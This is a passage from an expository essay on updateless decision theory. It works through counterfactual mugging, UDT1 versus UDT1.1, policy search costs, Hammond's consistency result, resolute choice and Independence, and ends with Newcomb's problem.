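The best policy also depends on the prior probability of heads, h. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth 10,100h and refusing is worth 100, so the agent should pay if h is above 1/101. In the example that introduces SUDT, a coin has landed on a side that had a 1/1,000 chance, and the agent must now choose between saving the world and destroying it. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have saved the world only if it expected the agent to choose destruction here. A policy of choosing to save the world therefore saves it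 with probability 1/1,000, while a policy of choosing destruction saves it with probability 999/1,000, so under SUDT the agent should destroy it.

Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* showed that the answer also depends on which other predictors the agent thought it might meet. One of them invented "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. The agent is about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega, which tosses its coin as usual. An agent that would pay Omega gains $4,950 on average if Omega comes out, and one that would refuse gains $10,000 if No-mega does. Paying is therefore the better policy if 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, which is true when p is below about 0.33.

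Another reader did this calculation for a prize ten times the payment and got a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31. The reader concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT pays are incomplete, which is fair because those explanations leave No-mega out of the prior. An updateless agent that sees Omega come out of the box knows it hasn't met No-mega, but it still counts the worlds where it meets No-mega.

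### When only the worse-off world counts

All these calculations add up separate scores for the worlds. Suppose instead that the worlds coexist and the agent cares only about its balance in whichever world leaves it poorer. Step 7 then has to change, because the agent no longer takes a weighted sum. It compares policies by

U(π) = min(balance on heads, balance on tails)

Paying gives min(10,100, 0) = 0, and refusing gives min(100, 100) = 100, so the agent refuses.

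This agent hasn't updated. Like the agent that pays, it considered both worlds and chose its policy before observing anything. Refusing to pay therefore doesn't prove that an agent updates, unless we also know what it wants. The worst-off rule is extreme, though, because it ignores the weights. This agent would refuse even if tails had only one chance in a million, provided that the tails world counts at all.

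An agent with a milder dislike of inequality may still pay. Suppose it values a policy at its average balance minus k times the gap between the two worlds' balances. Refusing leaves no gap and is worth $100. Paying is worth $5,050 − $10,100k, so the agent still pays if k is below about 0.49.

As with Dai's U(E1, E2, …), neither agent needs to give up expected utility. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies utilities that depend on both what happened and what would have happened under other decisions. It shows that such preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when they compare whole sets of potential outcomes, where each set gives what would happen under every possible decision.

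Looking at a minimum can also lead an agent with an exclusive model to refuse, but for a different reason. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that may have several hypotheses about its environment and no probabilities for them. It scores each candidate policy by its lowest expected reward under any hypothesis. The method can handle predictors because it allows the environment to depend on the policy. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, it has one hypothesis and uses the ordinary average, so paying scores $5,050. If it knows only that the chance of heads is at least h, paying scores $10,100h, which is more than the $100 for refusing when h is above 1/101. If it can't rule out a coin that always lands tails, paying scores $0 and the agent refuses.

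Better information about the coin could persuade this cautious agent to adopt the policy of paying. The agent that cares about its poorer self already knows the coin is fair and still refuses, so better information would not change its decision.

### From single answers to whole policies

In counterfactual mugging, the agent chooses in only one situation, so choosing a policy and choosing an action before updating are equivalent. They can differ when the agent chooses in more than one situation, and Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT1, gave wrong answers in some of these cases.

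A UDT1 agent that receives input X compares the possible outputs Y. In McAllister's notation, it computes

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the worlds unfold as E if the agent answers Y to input X. The agent doesn't update on X, which only tells it which of its answers it is choosing. It also doesn't choose its answers to other inputs. M has to supply beliefs about those, and Dai had assumed that with reasonable beliefs the best overall policy would emerge from the separate choices.

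In 2010 Dai found an apparent counterexample. Someone copies the agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

If copy 1's choosing A would imply that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry its choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, so both options are worth nothing. If its choosing A would instead imply that copy 2 chooses B, then by the same symmetry its choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses A, so both options are worth $10. Either way, copy 1 is indifferent, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

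UDT1 can get the right answer here if it is given the right beliefs. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to copy 2 choosing B when the input is 1, and probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A when the input is 2. Then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both beliefs are correct. But whoever writes that M has to solve the problem first and then build the solution into the agent's beliefs. With enough freedom in choosing M, one could make UDT1 give any answer, including the worst.

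UDT1.1 sets the input aside and compares whole policies:

| Copy 1's answer | Copy 2's answer | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies run the same search and break ties in the same way, so both choose the same policy, such as A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Each copy looks at its number only after choosing the policy, and then finds its own answer in it. Dai offers this fix only for agents with the same source code and preferences. Agents that broke ties differently or had different preferences could still choose badly.

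The trouble also arises when the worlds are mutually exclusive, so it doesn't come from copying. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example with two such worlds. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is clearly to take $20 whatever the coin shows.

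A UDT1 agent may take $10. Suppose it thinks its counterfactual self would take $20 with probability r, regardless of its own choice. Taking $20 is then worth 20r and taking $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so it takes $10 if r is below 1/3. If it has the same belief on heads and on tails, it takes $10 in both cases, so it was right to think its counterfactual self unlikely to take $20. UDT1.1 compares policies instead. Always taking $20 is worth $20, always taking $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing.

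*UDT1.01* explains the failure by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in a game. Because the players don't update, each cares about all the worlds, so they all have the same utility function. If they updated, each would care only about its own branch. Even players with the same utility function can settle on a worse outcome than one available to them. When both take $10, neither can do better by changing its own answer alone, because a mismatch pays nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several, some much worse than others. UDT1 can stay at a bad one because it looks for improvements one player at a time, whereas UDT1.1 can change all the players' choices at once.

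### An urn and ordinary updating

An example in Dai's founding post shows how an agent can learn from observations without updating. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. A prediction of 0.5 scores −1, and a certain, correct prediction scores 0. The agent wants the highest average total score.

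In this problem, a world is an order in which the colours can be drawn, and a situation is the list of colours drawn so far. There are 252 worlds, all equally likely.

Take the situation after one red ball. Of the 252 orders, 126 begin with red. The next ball is red in 56 of these and white in 70. If the policy says x in this situation, that prediction contributes

(56 log₂ x + 70 log₂(1 − x)) / 252

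to the average total. This is highest when x = 56/126 = 4/9. An agent that updated would reason that four of the nine remaining balls are red and say the same thing. The updateless agent got there with the original weights. The 126 orders that begin with white are still in its sum, but nothing in them depends on x.

By the same argument, the best policy's prediction after any sequence of draws is the fraction of remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then white three times. The first three predictions were 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, and the last three were 0, because no red balls remained. The total score was about −7.98.

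Any other order would have given the same total, because the probabilities this policy gives to the colours that come up always multiply to 1/252, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and said 0.5 each time would score −10.

### When the two methods agree

The urn and the umbrella have a common structure. Take the simplest case, in which each world puts the agent in exactly one situation, the policy doesn't affect which one, and the outcome depends only on what the agent does there. The prior sum then breaks into separate parts:

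EU(π) = Σ (over situations s) Σ (over worlds w where s arises) P(w) · u(o(w, π(s)))

The agent can maximize each inner sum separately, and updating on s only rescales that sum, as it did for the walker with the umbrella. So the best policy prescribes the same actions an updating agent would choose, except where actions tie for best or the prior gives a situation no weight. Differences in those cases don't change the policy's score.

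*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) extends this to agents that act more than once. If the agent forgets nothing, only its own moves and chance affect what happens, and the game is certain to end, then the agent can work backwards from the last decisions, updating at each one. If its utility is also a sum of amounts earned at each move, it may be able to solve each situation separately. The urn is such a case, because a prediction affects neither later draws nor later scores.

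AlephNeil names two ways this can fail. An agent may forget, so that it meets the same situation more than once without knowing it. Or something in the world may respond to the agent's strategy for a situation, even if the agent never carries it out. AlephNeil calls such things "telepathic robots", and the predictor in counterfactual mugging is an example.

An agent's preferences can also make the two methods lead to different choices, even if the agent remembers everything and nobody predicts it. In the coin version of the vaccine problem, an agent that wanted at least one protected world did best by taking different vaccines on heads and tails. Suppose vaccine A is slightly more likely to work. An agent that stopped considering the other world after seeing the coin would take A either way, and so lose the certainty that at least one world is protected.

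For separable preferences, *Updateless decision theories*, an entry on the technical explanation website Arbital, distinguishes updating from updateless methods by the kinds of problem that are a fair test of each. An updating agent can expect to do well if its payoff depends only on how it behaves given the inputs it actually received. An updateless agent can also cope if its payoff depends on how it would behave given inputs it never received.

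Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection does better whenever the methods disagree. A policy can tell the agent to act exactly as if it had updated, so an agent that compares all policies can choose any updating agent's plan, as well as plans that no updating agent would carry out. The claim must be true when policies are scored under the prior, but it doesn't establish that an agent that has seen the coin land should still be guided by those scores.

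### The cost of comparing policies

If every situation offers the same number of actions, the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of situations. The walker with the umbrella had two actions and two situations, so there were 2² = 4 policies. In the urn problem, the agent must make a prediction in each of 671 situations. If it could choose only among the 11 values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it would have 11⁶⁷¹ policies, a number with 699 digits. Because it can treat the situations separately, it needs to compare only 671 × 11 = 7,381 options.

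When predictors are present, that shortcut may not be available. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that observes and acts at each of n steps. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with n, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 situations and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

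No search method can avoid this in every environment. *UDT1.01* points out that for any policy, some environment rewards that policy and punishes all others, even those that differ from it in a single situation, so trying similar policies there gives no hint about which one is rewarded. Describing such environments in general takes a table with an entry for every policy, and the agent needs all that information before it observes anything. The post therefore suggests that further progress depends on restricting attention to environments with more structure.

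Forgetting also makes the search hard. The agent that visited the room with two buttons earned $180 on average by pressing X both times, when each press succeeded with probability 0.9. It can earn more by randomizing. If it presses Y with probability y on each visit, its expected earnings are 180 + 90y − 121.5y² dollars. The best value of y is about 0.37, which earns about $197 on average.

If the agent visits a single situation twice, the best policy is at the top of a simple curve, but with many situations the agent has to maximize a polynomial in many variables, which may have many separate peaks. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard. This means that a method that was always fast would also give fast solutions to a huge range of search problems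 that have no known fast solution. They also proved that even getting close to the best policy is hard.

The agent could settle for a policy that it can't improve by changing some of its probabilities while holding the rest fixed. This standard has a weakness like the one that leaves both selves with $10. Tewolde and colleagues also found that one natural version of it, which combines evidential decision theory with a particular way of assigning beliefs to a forgetful agent, is also NP-hard to meet. Keeping a short list of candidate policies, as the worst-case agent does, makes the computation for each decision manageable, but the agent can't do better than the best policy on its list.

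## Keeping to the policy after the observation

The agent has compared its policies and found that paying beats refusing by $4,950. Then the coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for $100. The agent still has the money and would suffer no penalty for refusing.

People mostly agree about the easier versions of this problem. According to LessWrong's reference page on counterfactual mugging, the general view is that an agent should commit itself before the toss if it can. Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the predictor keeps coming back with new coins, because paying makes a $10,000 prize more likely next time. An agent that considers only what its acts cause seems to have the same reason to pay. The dispute is about an agent that made no commitment and will never meet the predictor again.

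### The case for refusing

The agent knows the coin landed tails and can't change that, so it seems reasonable to compare only the outcomes that are still possible. The agent has its $100 in one and not in the other, and it doesn't get the $10,000 in either.

Refusing is also consistent with everything the agent has seen, because the predictor in counterfactual mugging asks everyone for $100 when the coin lands tails, including those it correctly predicts will refuse and keep the money. Parfit's hitchhiker is different. In that problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveller from the desert only after predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. If the driver predicts well, travellers who would refuse to pay are still in the desert.

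LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* makes a related distinction between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" cases. In an all-upside case, such as the hitchhiker's, an updateless agent does better in the situation it is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case because the benefit goes to another possible self. Someone who refuses to pay can therefore accept every calculation in favour of the policy and still ask why they should give up money to benefit that other self.

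The argument for refusing relies on two claims about the heads world, that it no longer matters and that nothing the agent does now can affect it. The second claim is true of causal effects. But the forecast on heads depends on the same computation as the agent's answer on tails, so if the agent's reasoning ends in refusal, an accurate predictor would have paid nothing on heads. A refuser can accept this and reply that what would have happened on heads no longer matters, but then the argument depends entirely on the first claim.

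How convincing that claim is depends on the model. In an exclusive model, tails means that the heads world isn't actual. In a coexisting model, an agent that sees tails learns only which of its worlds it is looking at, and the heads world counts as much as it did before. That agent has reason to pay, even without any commitment to an earlier plan, if it values a gain of $10,000 in the heads world more than a loss of $100 in the tails world. Most agents would, though one that cares only about its poorer self would not. It is harder to explain why an agent with an exclusive model should pay.

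### Betting on the coin beforehand

Chris Leong asked what was wrong with an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves. cousin_it replied with an argument for paying that doesn't involve averaging over heads and tails.

Suppose that agents can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. A refuser that doesn't bet gains nothing and loses nothing. A payer can do better than that on both sides by betting $5,050 on tails:

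| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, no bet | $0 | $0 |
| Pays, no bet | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Pays, bets $5,050 on tails | 10,000 − 5,050 = $4,950 | 5,050 − 100 = $4,950 |

A refuser can't catch up with a payer by betting on the coin. If the refuser bets $X on heads, it gets X on heads and −X on tails. The payer can bet X − 5,050 on heads, where a negative number means a bet on tails. The payer then gets 4,950 + X on heads and 4,950 − X on tails, which is $4,950 more than the refuser either way.

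The refuser can't do the same to the payer. If the payer bets y on heads and the refuser bets x, the payer's lead is 10,000 + y − x on heads and −100 − y + x on tails. These add up to 9,900 whatever the bets are, so the payer is ahead on at least one of the two outcomes.

The argument also holds at bad odds. At even odds, a payer that stakes any amount between $100 and $10,000 on tails ends up with more than a refuser that doesn't bet, whichever way the coin lands. If a bookmaker paid winnings of only ten cents per dollar staked, a payer that staked $5,000 would end up with $5,000 on heads and $400 on tails.

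With the bet, even an agent that cares only about its balance in whichever world leaves it poorer should pay. That agent refused before because paying lost it money on tails, but now paying leaves it $4,950 up in both worlds. An agent that dislikes inequality between the worlds has no reason to object either, because it gains the same amount in each.

Leong replied that the agent in the original problem gets no warning. If it knew enough to place the bet, it could have committed itself to paying, and nobody disputes that it should. This seems right. The betting also doesn't remove the incentive to refuse, because when tails comes up, the payer has just won $5,050 and would be $100 richer if it now refused to pay the predictor. So cousin_it has a good argument for being the kind of agent that pays, and it works against someone who distrusts averages, but it doesn't give that agent a further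 reason to hand over the money once the coin has landed.

### A predictor that asks on both sides

Leong and cousin_it also came up independently with a version that needs no advance notice, which Leong posted in December 2019 as the "Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma". The predictor now asks for $100 however the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

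| Policy | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Suppose an agent sees heads and treats what it would have done on tails as fixed. Paying would cost it $100 and wouldn't affect the prize, which depends only on what it would have done on tails, so it refuses. It would refuse on tails for the same reason, so it gets nothing. It could have had $9,900 for certain by paying in both cases.

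One reader suggested that an agent could pay here without being updateless. It could treat its answer on heads as evidence of what it would have answered on tails, since it would have reasoned in much the same way. But the agent sees something different in each case, so the two answers need not match, and the two middle rows of the table are perfectly good policies.

Leong concluded that never caring about one's counterfactual selves isn't a viable position, and that caring about them only in problems like this one would be unprincipled. The first claim seems right, at least for agents whose answers aren't linked. The second is less clear. When the predictor asks on both sides, an agent that pays is better off in its own world whichever way the coin lands, which isn't true in the original problem. Someone could use that difference as a principle for paying in the symmetric version and refusing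 in the original, although they would have to give up the rule that what happens on the other side of the coin never matters.

### Whether each side assumes its conclusion

Leong was looking for a good reason to pay more than defending refusal, and didn't think a higher average payoff was one. The argument for taking counterfactual worlds into account is that agents that do so get more on average. But that average includes the counterfactual worlds, and whether they should count is the question the argument was meant to settle.

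Demski replied that Leong's objection was the circular one, because including worlds the agent knows it isn't in is a problem only if one already thinks the agent should judge its options after updating. Demski also thought that the averaging argument had an independent starting point. People discussing counterfactual mugging are thinking ahead, before they have seen the coin land, and the problem's description includes both heads and tails. From their standpoint, paying is the best strategy. Demski thinks this is the standpoint that matters because the purpose of decision theory is to guide one's future actions. Someone who considers tails in isolation is considering a different problem, in which a stranger asks for $100 for no reason.

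Demski also objected to judging problems by each theory's own standards. A causal decision theorist who analyzes decision problems causally will conclude that agents should reason causally, and proponents of other theories will endorse their own theories in the same way. Choosing between the theories therefore requires something outside them.

Leong called Demski's account of what decision theory is for "effectively an attempt at proof-by-definition". People can imagine a future mugging, but they can also imagine being in the middle of one, when it is too late to commit to anything. The problem requires heads to be counterfactual rather than actual. Leong admitted to having no argument from first principles for considering only the tails world, but said that most people would start there and would need a strong argument to change their minds.

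The two of them disagree about whether to judge the agent from before the toss, counting both possible results, or from after it, counting only the one that happened. Because they disagree about which results count, neither can refute the other by adding up the payoffs.

Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* partly concedes this. Its main argument for paying is for readers who accept average performance as the measure. But its idea that one agent's decisions shouldn't work against each other also yields a weaker test, Pareto-optimality, which doesn't need an average. By this test, an agent is in conflict with itself if some other set of choices would be better for at least one of its decision points and worse for none.

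Always refusing fails this test in the symmetric problem, because always paying gives the agent $9,900 instead of nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the original problem, paying on tails makes the agent worse off if it cares only about the tails world, so the test does not rule out refusing.

Demski accepts that result. An agent may treat how the coin actually lands as part of its "moral uncertainty", meaning its uncertainty about what is worth caring about. It can then refuse to pay because it wants its utility in the real world and not in some other one. An agent that treated every fact this way would be fully updateful, and one that was certain of its values from the start would be fully updateless. Demski says that this picture isn't completely worked out. It still turns much of the dispute about paying into a question about what the agent cares about, as a coexisting model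 also does.

### Hammond's result

Economists and philosophers had been arguing for decades about whether a choice made partway through a plan should depend on branches that chance has already ruled out. This question is similar but involves no predictors.

The usual reason for saying no comes from a defence of expected utility. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, sets out its two steps. People who don't maximize expected utility violate certain axioms, and people who violate the axioms are disposed to make sequences of choices that are guaranteed to leave them worse off than they could have been. For the Independence axiom, the best-known argument of this kind comes from a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, which uses two principles:

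- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out whatever plan it made before the uncertainty was resolved.
- Consequentialism: the agent's choice at any point depends only on what is still possible from there. (This has nothing to do with the ethical theory of the same name.)

Hammond showed that an agent that satisfies both principles must also satisfy Independence.

An example with figures from the Allais paradox shows why. A woman has an 11% chance of reaching a table where she can choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If she doesn't reach the table, she gets nothing. Planning to take the sure million gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, and planning to take the gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million. She now prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, but would prefer the sure million if she were at the table.

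Her preferences violate Independence. She prefers the million to the gamble, but she doesn't prefer an 11% chance of the million to an 11% chance of the gamble when she gets nothing otherwise. If she reaches the table and considers only what is still possible, she takes the million and abandons her plan. If she keeps to her plan, she lets her choice depend on the 89% chance of nothing that she has already escaped. Unless her preferences change, she can't both keep to her plan and consider only what is still possible.

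Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, uses the same kind of decision tree. On its own, the argument rules out preferences that reverse, like the woman's, but it doesn't rule out preferring A to B while being indifferent between a gamble that yields A or C and the same gamble with B in place of A. Gustafsson needs further assumptions, including that preferences are complete and transitive, to get the version of Independence that expected utility theory requires.

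*On The Independence Axiom* emphasizes that Hammond's result allows an agent to violate Independence and still carry out all its plans, provided it gives up consequentialism.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that values every dollar equally satisfies Independence, yet it plans to pay before the toss and, if it is a consequentialist, refuses afterwards. In Hammond's decision trees, the payoffs on one branch don't depend on what the agent would do on another, but the predictor creates that dependence. So even an agent with orthodox preferences has to give up one of the two principles here, and an updateless agent gives up consequentialism.

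### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* distinguishes three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A naive chooser adopts the plan it likes best and drops it when its preferences change. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and considers only plans that it would carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and sticks to it.

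Suppose that, before the woman knows whether she will reach the table, someone offers to bind her to the gamble for a $1,000 fee. She would still rather have the 10% chance of $5 million, less the fee, than an 11% chance of $1 million.

| Chooser | Before the draw | At the table | What she gets overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to gamble, sees no need to pay | Takes the million | 11% chance of $1 million |
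| Sophisticated | Expects to take the million, so pays the fee | Has to gamble | 10% chance of $5 million, less $1,000 |
| Resolute | Plans to gamble, pays nothing | Gambles | 10% chance of $5 million |

The sophisticated chooser pays $1,000 for something that the resolute chooser gets for free. A naive chooser can do even worse, because someone could charge her a little to switch her plan from the million to the gamble, and then charge her again at the table to switch back.

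*On The Independence Axiom* originally said that sophisticated choosers were safe from money pumps, which are series of offers that exploit an agent's preferences. Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that the usual definition also covers cases where an agent understands the whole problem in advance and still pays for something it could have had for free. Sophisticated choosers sometimes do this. The author agreed and added a note saying so.

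If the same three choosers hear about counterfactual mugging in advance, the naive one intends to pay but then refuses. The sophisticated one knows it would refuse, so it would sign Nesov's contract, and would pay any amount below $4,950 to do so. The resolute one pays. But if they first hear of the arrangement after the coin has landed, all three refuse, because even the resolute chooser has no earlier plan to stick to.

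An updateless agent pays in that case too. It works out which policy would have been best under its prior and follows it, even if it never adopted that policy beforehand. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* disliked resolute choice because it needs a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy, which is hard to identify outside toy problems. UDT needs a prior but no such time. Without one, though, it needs a justification for following a plan that nobody made.

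### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a chapter against resolute choice. Thornley summarizes its main point as a dilemma. When it is time to carry out the plan, a resolute chooser may still prefer to do something else. If so, it acts against its own preferences by following the plan, which seems irrational. If it has instead changed its preferences to fit the plan, it has done nothing to defend the preferences it started with.

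A resolute chooser might answer that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason when the agent adopted the plan, but the alternative has since changed. At the table, the woman is comparing the gamble with a million for certain, rather than with an 11% chance of a million.

Adopting the plan doesn't make it impossible to deviate, because she can still reach for the million. If adopting a plan did remove that option, adopting it would be an extra move, like signing a contract, that the original problem didn't offer.

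She could also care about sticking to her plans, so that getting a million after breaking her plan is worse for her than getting a million without breaking it. Gustafsson finds this irrational, because whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply, and having once adopted it isn't a reason to follow it. Gustafsson treats a preference for not being money-pumped in the same way, because a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

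An updateless agent ranks paying above refusing before the toss, and it still does so on tails, because it uses the same prior both times. It doesn't fit neatly into either half of the dilemma, since it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. *On The Independence Axiom* gives a similar answer for agents that value their whole trajectory through a problem. The updateless agent pays because of the $10,000 on heads, not because it values keeping to its plan for its own sake.

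Gustafsson could reply that on tails the $10,000 is as irrelevant as a broken plan. But this reply relies on what the book calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at a point depends only on the parts of the tree one can still reach. This principle is very close to Hammond's consequentialism. *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that Gustafsson's arguments against resoluteness assume separability, and that updateless agents succeed in some problems only by rejecting it. So the dilemma shouldn't worry anyone who already rejects separability, though it may well persuade people who are undecided.

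Avoiding exploitation doesn't prove that the updateless agent is right. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because the rationality of actions may be local rather than global. On that view, an agent that refuses can have chosen correctly at every step even if it does worse over the whole problem.

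An agent that models the worlds as coexisting has an easier answer to Gustafsson. If it wants at least one of two worlds protected, it can take vaccine A on heads and B on tails, even when A is likelier to work. On tails, it takes B because the person in the heads world who took A still counts and B complements their choice, not because it is honouring an old plan.

### Whether updatelessness undermines expected utility

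Garrabrant made the point that the known arguments for utility assume an agent stops caring about ruled-out worlds in a December 2022 comment under *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. Garrabrant also holds there that reflectively stable agents, which would not want to change how they make decisions, are updateless, and concludes that the whole concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake. In Garrabrant's view, people should have noticed this when updatelessness was discovered, and John von Neumann missed it because he "was too busy inventing the entire field".

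A consequentialist that could rewrite itself before the coin toss would turn itself into an agent that pays. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point about Parfit's hitchhiker and concludes that consequentialism isn't stable. But an agent that first gets the chance to rewrite itself after the coin lands tails has no such reason to pay for that toss. It would only want to become an agent that pays on future tosses.

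Hammond's result also shows that the argument for Independence relies on consequentialism, the assumption that Garrabrant objects to. Another forum reader went further, arguing that arguments for expected utility assume an agent's many decisions must be consistent with each other. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so it has no other decisions to be consistent with. This is a good reason to think that consistency doesn't force an updateless agent to maximize expected utility, though not a reason to think that the agent shouldn't do so.

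*On The Independence Axiom*, published in March 2026, goes further and recommends giving up expected utility altogether. It presents updateless decision theory and ergodicity economics, a separate research programme about growth over time, as two routes to this conclusion. Several readers weren't convinced. One thought the post had shown that agents can drop consequentialism without being exploited, but not that they should. An agent that drops it will sometimes take an option it likes less than another available one. This is a more general version of the earlier case for refusing. The same reader pointed out that agents that obey Independence also stick to their plans, so sticking to a plan is no evidence of violating the axiom.

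Steven Byrnes asked whether, in a free market full of different AI agents, those that follow the axiom would gradually gain control of more resources. Someone suggested in reply that the answer depends on the measure of success. If it is the expected value of the resources, agents that maximize expected resources will do well, but another measure would favour other agents. Leong had made much the same complaint about judging the payer by its average.

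In a comment on the post, Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without Independence. By Dai's account, the 2009 post on indexical uncertainty questioned the axiom, Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and the write-up of UDT followed two months later. As far as Dai knows, nobody has yet replaced the write-up's placeholder for mathematical uncertainty. The comment doesn't mention the doubts Dai expressed in 2024 about whether the vaccine game violates the axiom. It is good evidence of how Dai arrived at UDT, but not good evidence that agents following UDT must violate Independence.

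Another commenter cited the philosopher Lara Buchak's analogy, in *Risk and Rationality*, between choice under uncertainty and population ethics. Someone may prefer a more equal population even if its total welfare is lower. Similarly, an agent that doesn't follow the Independence axiom might care about how fortunes are spread among its possible future selves. The comparison is natural in a coexisting model, where all those selves count, but in an exclusive model only one of them will ever exist, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's reason for accepting Independence still applies.

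### Independence for policies and for branches

In the most useful reply to *On The Independence Axiom*, a commenter denied that UDT violates Independence. The commenter thought that UDT violates only "common sense independence" and that an updateless agent still obeys the axiom when it chooses a policy.

This is easy to check for an agent that starts with $100 and values every dollar equally. Paying is worth $5,050 under the prior, and refusing is worth $100. Now suppose the whole game takes place only with probability r, and that otherwise the agent gets something else, C, worth v. The two policies are then worth:

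Pay: 5,050r + (1 − r)v

Refuse: 100r + (1 − r)v

Paying is better by 4,950r, whatever C is. The agent ranks the policies the same way with or without the extra chance of C, as Independence requires.

On the tails branch by itself, though, $100 is better than $0, and the agent chooses $0. It breaks the common-sense rule that one should take the better result on each branch without regard to the others. That rule follows from the axiom only if the result on the other branch stays the same. The table gives the agent's average balance in three cases:

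| Balance on heads | Keep the $100 on tails | Pay the $100 on tails | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 whatever it does | $100 | $50 | Keep |
| $10,100 whatever it does | $5,100 | $5,050 | Keep |
| Set by the predictor | $100 | $5,050 | Pay |

When the heads balance is fixed, the agent keeps its $100, whatever that balance is. It pays only when paying changes the heads balance, and in that case the axiom does not apply to the tails branch taken by itself.

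The post's author granted that an updateless agent's preferences over policies could satisfy Independence, but said the real target was how economists and financial advisers apply the axiom to individual gambles. The author added that one can always rescue the axiom by applying it at some higher level. That is a reasonable complaint about rescuing axioms, but policies aren't an arbitrary higher level for an updateless agent, because they are what it chooses between.

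The agent that wants at least one world protected breaks the branch-by-branch rule more thoroughly, and does so without a predictor. Suppose that vaccine A works with probability 0.6 and vaccine B works otherwise. If the person in the heads world takes A, then the chance that at least one world is protected is 1 if the person in the tails world takes B and 0.6 if they take A. If the person in the heads world takes B, the chance is 1 if the person in the tails world takes A and 0.4 if they take B. The agent's preference on tails therefore reverses, even though the heads result is the same for both options in each comparison. The agent can still rank whole policies by their chance of success, and that ranking obeys Independence. It breaks the branch-by-branch rule because its goal involves both worlds, and it would have that goal even without updateless decision theory.

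## Dividing up the worlds in Newcomb's problem

Taking the better result on each branch is safe only if nothing else changes with the choice. In counterfactual mugging, the heads balance clearly does change with the choice, because of the predictor. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a predictor but no coin, and people disagree about whether anything else changes with the choice.

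An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing the agent does now can cause the contents to change.

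### Full or empty, right or wrong

The obvious way to divide the worlds is by what the opaque box contains:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the box is full, and suppose it doesn't depend on what the agent does. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so it is better for every value of p. Decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing.

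The same four outcomes can also be divided by whether the forecast is right:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither choice is better in both columns. If the forecast is 99% likely to be right whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

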